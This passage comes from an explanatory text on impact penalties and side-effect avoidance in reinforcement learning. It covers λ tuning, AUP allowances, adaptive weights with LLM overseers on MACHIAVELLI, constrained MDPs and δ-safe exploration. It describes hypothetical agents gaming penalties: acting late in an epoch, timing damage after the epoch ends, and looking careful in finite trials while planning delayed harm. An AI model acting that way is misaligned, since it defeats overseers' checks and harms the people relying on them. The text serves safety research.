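In the vase example, the smallest λ that spared the vase ranged from 0.2 to several billion, depending on the formula, the discount factor and the length of the task. Those calculations assumed that we understand the robot completely. A designer choosing λ for a real agent usually doesn't know how much the agent would gain from doing damage, or how the deviation measure will score the changes the job requires.

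### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

If the penalty's weight λ is too low, the agent still causes damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values in between can be very small and hard to find safely.

For example, suppose that driving the delivery robot's long route wears a permanent track in the gravel, which bothers nobody, and that the deviation measure assigns the track a distance of h. Under an accumulated penalty, the robot earns 1 − λ per step on the short route, 0.8 − λh on the long route and 0 if it does nothing. It takes the long route only if λ lies between 0.2/(1 − h) and 0.8/h.

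| Distance scored for the track (h) | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.89 (no λ works) |

The range is wide if the measure scores the track far below the vase, and it disappears once h reaches 0.8.

A designer who doesn't know these numbers might start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does its job. Lindner and colleagues point out that this search can go straight from inaction to harm. With h = 0.75, if the designer starts at λ = 3 and halves it each time, the robot does nothing at 3 and 1.5, then breaks the vase at 0.75.

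A poor deviation measure can also mean that no value of λ is safe. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty counts a kilogram of oxygen the same as a kilogram of poison, so the AI picks the reaction that releases the least waste, even if that waste is the most toxic. Any λ either shuts the plant down or leaves this risk in place.

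Naiff and Goel add that the designer may misjudge whether a given λ is safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't. This is a particular problem for an agent that never stops, since any trial run is finite. A robot that clears its route by putting the vase on a slow conveyor belt will look careful in any trial that ends before the vase falls.

Some old experiments in SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP, illustrate these difficulties. In Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenters trained agents with many penalty weights on three tasks. When the task was to remove patterns, the choice among small weights hardly mattered. Above about 0.35, the agents' performance collapsed, and their side effects fell to near zero only after that. When the task was to create patterns, every agent scored lower than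 one that did nothing, on a combined score that gave up to 75 points for reward and subtracted 200 times the side effects. In the third task, agents had to reach an exit and could walk through either fragile or robust patterns. They didn't reliably learn to avoid the fragile ones at any weight.

These results are old, so they are weak evidence about what current agents could learn. But even a strong learner can collapse suddenly. The robot in the table knows its environment perfectly, yet with h = 0.9 it goes straight from breaking the vase to doing nothing as λ rises.

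### A limited allowance of impact

A designer can limit the agent's total impact instead of weighing impact against reward. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post by Turner, describes an early version of AUP that works this way. The unit of impact is the penalty for some tiny act, such as making one paperclip, and the designer allows the agent N units. The agent scores a plan by taking its utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting the plan's total penalty divided by N units. Any plan that exceeds the limit therefore scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing.

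The agent also has to keep track of the penalties it has already incurred. Otherwise its impact limit would reset with each new plan, and an agent that kept failing could press the same impactful button indefinitely. Turner's rule adds all past penalties to the penalty for any plan that involves acting.

This memory is a problem for an agent that never stops. If each delivery uses a hundredth of the allowance, the robot makes at most a hundred deliveries and then stands still forever. Turner therefore divided time into epochs, perhaps a hundred years each, and reset the past penalties at the start of each one. The allowance then limits impact within each epoch but not in total.

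Epochs also give an endless task end dates. The penalty measures impact only up to the end of the epoch, so it captures less of an action's long-term impact as that end approaches. Turner listed this as a flaw of the proposal and asked to what extent agents would wait until late in an epoch to act. An agent could also arrange for the damage to happen just after the epoch ends. Measuring impact over the same number of steps ahead from every step would remove the end dates, but Turner thought it would make the agent dynamically inconsistent.

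The allowance, N, also has to be set. Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent is useful. Nobody would know beforehand which new plans the next increase would allow. Abram Demski objected that this scheme invites greedy people to keep raising N. Turner accepted the objection, but saw no better way to find a workable level without relying on human values.

### A weight that adjusts itself

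A designer can let the weight move in response to what the agent does. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati let the designer choose a target rate of violations, α, instead of λ. Several overseers, which can be small language models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty Δ adds up how far these scores differ from the scores of a safe baseline action, much as AUP adds up differences in attainable value. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λΔ. Afterwards it observes a loss between 0 and 1 and changes the weight:

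λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(lossₜ − α)

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a step with a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level if one step in ten has a loss of 1.

To get the guarantee, we add up the changes in λ over T steps. The intermediate weights cancel, as the distances did in the distance-impact penalty, and leave

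λ_T − λ₀ = η × (total loss − αT)

Dividing by ηT gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT)

If λ has risen by 2 after 1,000 steps and η is 0.1, the average loss exceeds the target by 2/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.02. If λ had risen by the same amount after 100,000 steps, the excess would be only 0.0002.

This is useful only if λ can't keep rising. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action has no loss in any state and that every other action has some penalty. With finitely many states and actions, there is then a weight λ̄ above which the agent always takes the baseline action. At that point it has no more losses, so λ can pass λ̄ by at most one step of size η. If λ starts no higher than that, the average loss after T steps is at most

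α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary picks, and it doesn't require the run to end. It gets closer to the target the longer the agent runs.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which people have labelled the ethical violations, such as stealing or betrayal. The player was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overseers were five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each with its own ethical concern. The baseline action was whichever option had the fewest violations. The table gives the averages for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps.

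| Method | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates are close to the targets. The agent exceeded the strictest target by the largest proportion, and Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the excess term to vanish. With a target of 15%, the agent had fewer violations than without a penalty and lost no reward. The difference in reward is well within the variation between runs.

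### What a violation rate permits

A limit on the rate of violations allows small violations to go on forever. If a robot delivers a parcel every minute and α is 1%, it may commit about 14 violations a day for as long as it runs.

The rule also lets a long run of clean steps offset later violations. After 1,000 clean steps with α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, λ has fallen by 10, and it takes about 111 full violations in a row to bring it back. As stated, the rule even allows λ to go below zero, which would reward the agent for actions that concern the overseers. A floor at zero, which Overman and Bayati use in another experiment, limits how far λ can fall. The floor doesn't weaken the bound, since it can only make λ higher.

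Irreversible damage is harder to handle. Suppose the overseers give the short route a penalty of 1 while the vase is whole, and the long route almost no penalty. The robot spares the vase as long as λ is at least about 0.2. If the designer cautiously starts at λ = 5, λ drops by 0.01 at each clean step, and after about 480 steps the robot breaks the vase. Its average loss is about 0.2%, far below a target of 10%. λ rises by 0.09 and soon falls again. Once the vase is broken, the short route does no further damage, so the robot can take it forever at no loss.

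Breaking the vase counts as a loss only once because the theorem requires the baseline action to have zero loss in every state, including the state where the vase is already broken. If the designer instead assigned a loss of 1 to every step while the vase was broken, no action would be safe after the break. The weight would then rise by 0.09 per step without limit, and the robot would end up doing nothing.

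The method finds the right weight by letting the agent cause losses. This is reasonable when the loss is a rude remark in a game, but much less so when it is a broken vase. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions.

### Limits on the long-run average cost

Lindner and colleagues note that λ can also be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which a penalty gives the same solution as a limit on the penalized quantity. The designer could therefore set the limit directly, using a constrained Markov decision process. In this setup, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping a quantity, such as its long-run average distance from the baseline, within the limit.

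Suppose the robot's short route leaves mud in the hall for one step, until a caretaker removes it, and the long route leaves none. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction f of its trips, its average reward is 0.8 + 0.2f and its average impact is f. With a penalty of weight λ, it maximizes 0.8 + (0.2 − λ)f, so it always takes the long route if λ is above 0.2 and the short route if λ is below 0.2. If λ is exactly 0.2, it has no preference, so no weight makes the robot prefer mixing the two routes to always taking one of them.

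If the designer instead requires an average impact of at most 0.05, the robot takes the short route on 5% of its trips and earns 0.81. The designer has to decide how much mud is acceptable but doesn't need to know what the short route is worth to the robot. The best policy under such a limit may have to choose at random or keep count of past trips, because a fixed choice of route for each state can't produce 5%.

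The average has to be the long-run average, because a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on average cost, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. For example, a robot might keep the hall clean for 50 steps and then leave it muddy forever. If we scale discounted cost so that constant mud has a cost of 1, the robot's discounted cost at γ = 0.9 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. This is far below a limit of 0.05, but the long-run average cost is 1.

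A limit on the average cost also protects the vase if the cost is 1 at every step while the vase is broken. Breaking it would make the average 1, so no reward could justify it. But if somebody else breaks the vase, no policy can meet the limit, so the designer must decide beforehand what the robot should do in that case.

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn how to meet the limit while it runs. The usual method adjusts a multiplier up and down, much like the rule of Overman and Bayati. Yu and colleagues explain that this is awkward for an agent that plans ahead, because each change in the multiplier changes the reward, and therefore the state values the agent has been estimating.

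They keep the reward fixed and give the agent a memory. Its state includes a running total z of how far it has exceeded the limit so far, and its reward at each step is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the new total. The function Φ is zero while the total is at or below zero, then curves upwards, and finally rises in a straight line. The changes in Φ telescope, as in reward shaping, so after T steps the agent has its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final total. In the distance-impact penalty, discounting made the final term vanish. Here there is no discounting, and the total can keep growing, so the final term still matters.

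Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the reward the agent misses over T steps and the total by which it exceeds the limit grow no faster than about the square root of T. Under the same assumptions, the best earlier guarantees for computationally efficient methods grew as T to the power 2/3. For a million steps, the new bound is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, which may be large.

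This result has three limitations when applied to impact. The total is a signed sum, so a spotless month can offset a dirty one. The environment must also be "weakly communicating", the condition that Wan and colleagues set for learning without resets, which rules out avoidable damage that the agent can't undo. The proof therefore covers reversible damage such as mud, but not a room with a breakable vase, because the robot can keep the vase whole forever but can't repair it. Finally, the algorithm needs to know T in advance, so an endless run would have to be split into stretches.

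### Staying able to return

To guard against irreversible damage, a designer can limit the chance that the agent can't return to its home state, instead of limiting average cost. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a robot helicopter that learns to fly and can't recover on its own after a crash. They assume that someone recalls the agent at a random time, with the same chance at every step. A policy is δ-safe if the agent can then return home with probability at least δ. With δ = 0.99, the helicopter has at least a 99% chance of being able to land safely when recalled.

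Small examples show why simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden states isn't enough, because an action can be safe once but unsafe if the agent keeps repeating it. Knowing that some way back exists isn't enough either. If the way back is up on one possible map and left on another, an agent that can't tell which map is right may be stuck, even though both maps have a return path.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds the best way to return home from every state, allowing for its uncertainty about the environment. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process for the best exploration policy that keeps the return probability high enough. Every policy it accepts is δ-safe, but it may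 reject some δ-safe policies.

If we apply the definition only once, at the start of an endless run, a robot can satisfy it and still plan to break the vase. Suppose the home state is the room with the vase whole, and the robot has a 10% chance of being recalled at each step. A robot that takes the long route for about 44 steps and then breaks the vase can still return home with probability 99%, because the recall will probably come before the break. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm plans again after every step and takes the current state as its new home, so the planned break would stay 44 steps away and never happen.

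But a limit that resets at every step lets the risk build up. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of breaking the vase for good. Under δ = 0.99 the robot could take it, since it would still have a 99% chance of being able to return. If it keeps taking the shortcut, the vase will almost certainly break eventually. To prevent this, the designer would have to spread a single allowance of risk over the whole run, and in an endless run each step's share would have to shrink towards zero.

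Being able to return also doesn't rule out harm along the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a simulated rover on ground with a crater. A version that checked only whether states were safe soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether it could return judged every state reachable and explored unsafely. The full method checked both and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

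### What one reward function can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether an ordinary reward function, which assigns a single number to each state and action, could express such goals. A reward function expresses a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does, with the same states and discount factor.

Skalse and Abate first consider goals that combine several rewards. If one reward function can express such a goal, then some weighted sum of the rewards expresses it too. A penalty r − λd is a weighted sum, so if no λ expresses a designer's goal, no other way of combining r and d into one reward will either. A limit on d usually can't be expressed in one reward, because they prove that no single reward function expresses "maximize the task reward, provided that the other reward reaches a certain threshold", except in trivial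 cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

This approach also can't express a preference that puts impact strictly first and uses reward only to break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe when preferences need two numbers, with the second counting only if the first is equal. They find that optimal policies for such ordered rewards keep many of the desirable properties they have with a single reward, unlike optimal policies under constraints. The drawback is that, on the gravel track, a robot that puts impact first would never deliver a parcel if each delivery left a mark.

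Another class of requirements concerns what remains possible. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires only that the agent could return, so whether the agent obeys depends on where it could go, and therefore on how the environment works. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies correctly, but no single reward function does so in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

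For example, a robot could break a vase in either of two rooms, but only the second room has a machine that can restore it. Breaking the vase prevents the robot from returning to the earlier state in the first room but not in the second. A reward function that assigns the same reward to the same state and action in both rooms must be wrong in one of them.

The result depends on what we count as expressing a goal. If a goal is one desired policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some ordinary reward function makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment and the reward must therefore also compare imperfect ones.

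The choice of state also matters. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a related 2021 result: for any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no reward based on the current state can reproduce. A reward can do more if the state records more of the past, so Yu and colleagues add the running total to the state and then use a fixed reward to enforce the limit approximately.

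AUP gets around the result about modal goals in a limited sense. The designer writes one formula instead of a number for each state and action, and the agent computes the attainable values for its environment. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore small in the room with the repair machine and large in the other room. In any one room, the formula gives an ordinary reward function, which is consistent with the theorem. Skalse and Abate object to building such functions by hand because somebody would have to list every state from which return is possible. They count AUP, in which the agent does that work, among the existing methods for modal goals.

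But AUP penalizes lost abilities without forbidding their loss, so the agent will still break the vase if the reward is large enough. The penalty is also accurate only after the agent has learned what is possible. If a designer computes the penalties in a simulator with a repair machine and then freezes them, the robot will treat a real vase as repairable. If the robot keeps learning in the real room, its penalty for breaking the vase will be wrong until it learns that the damage is permanent.
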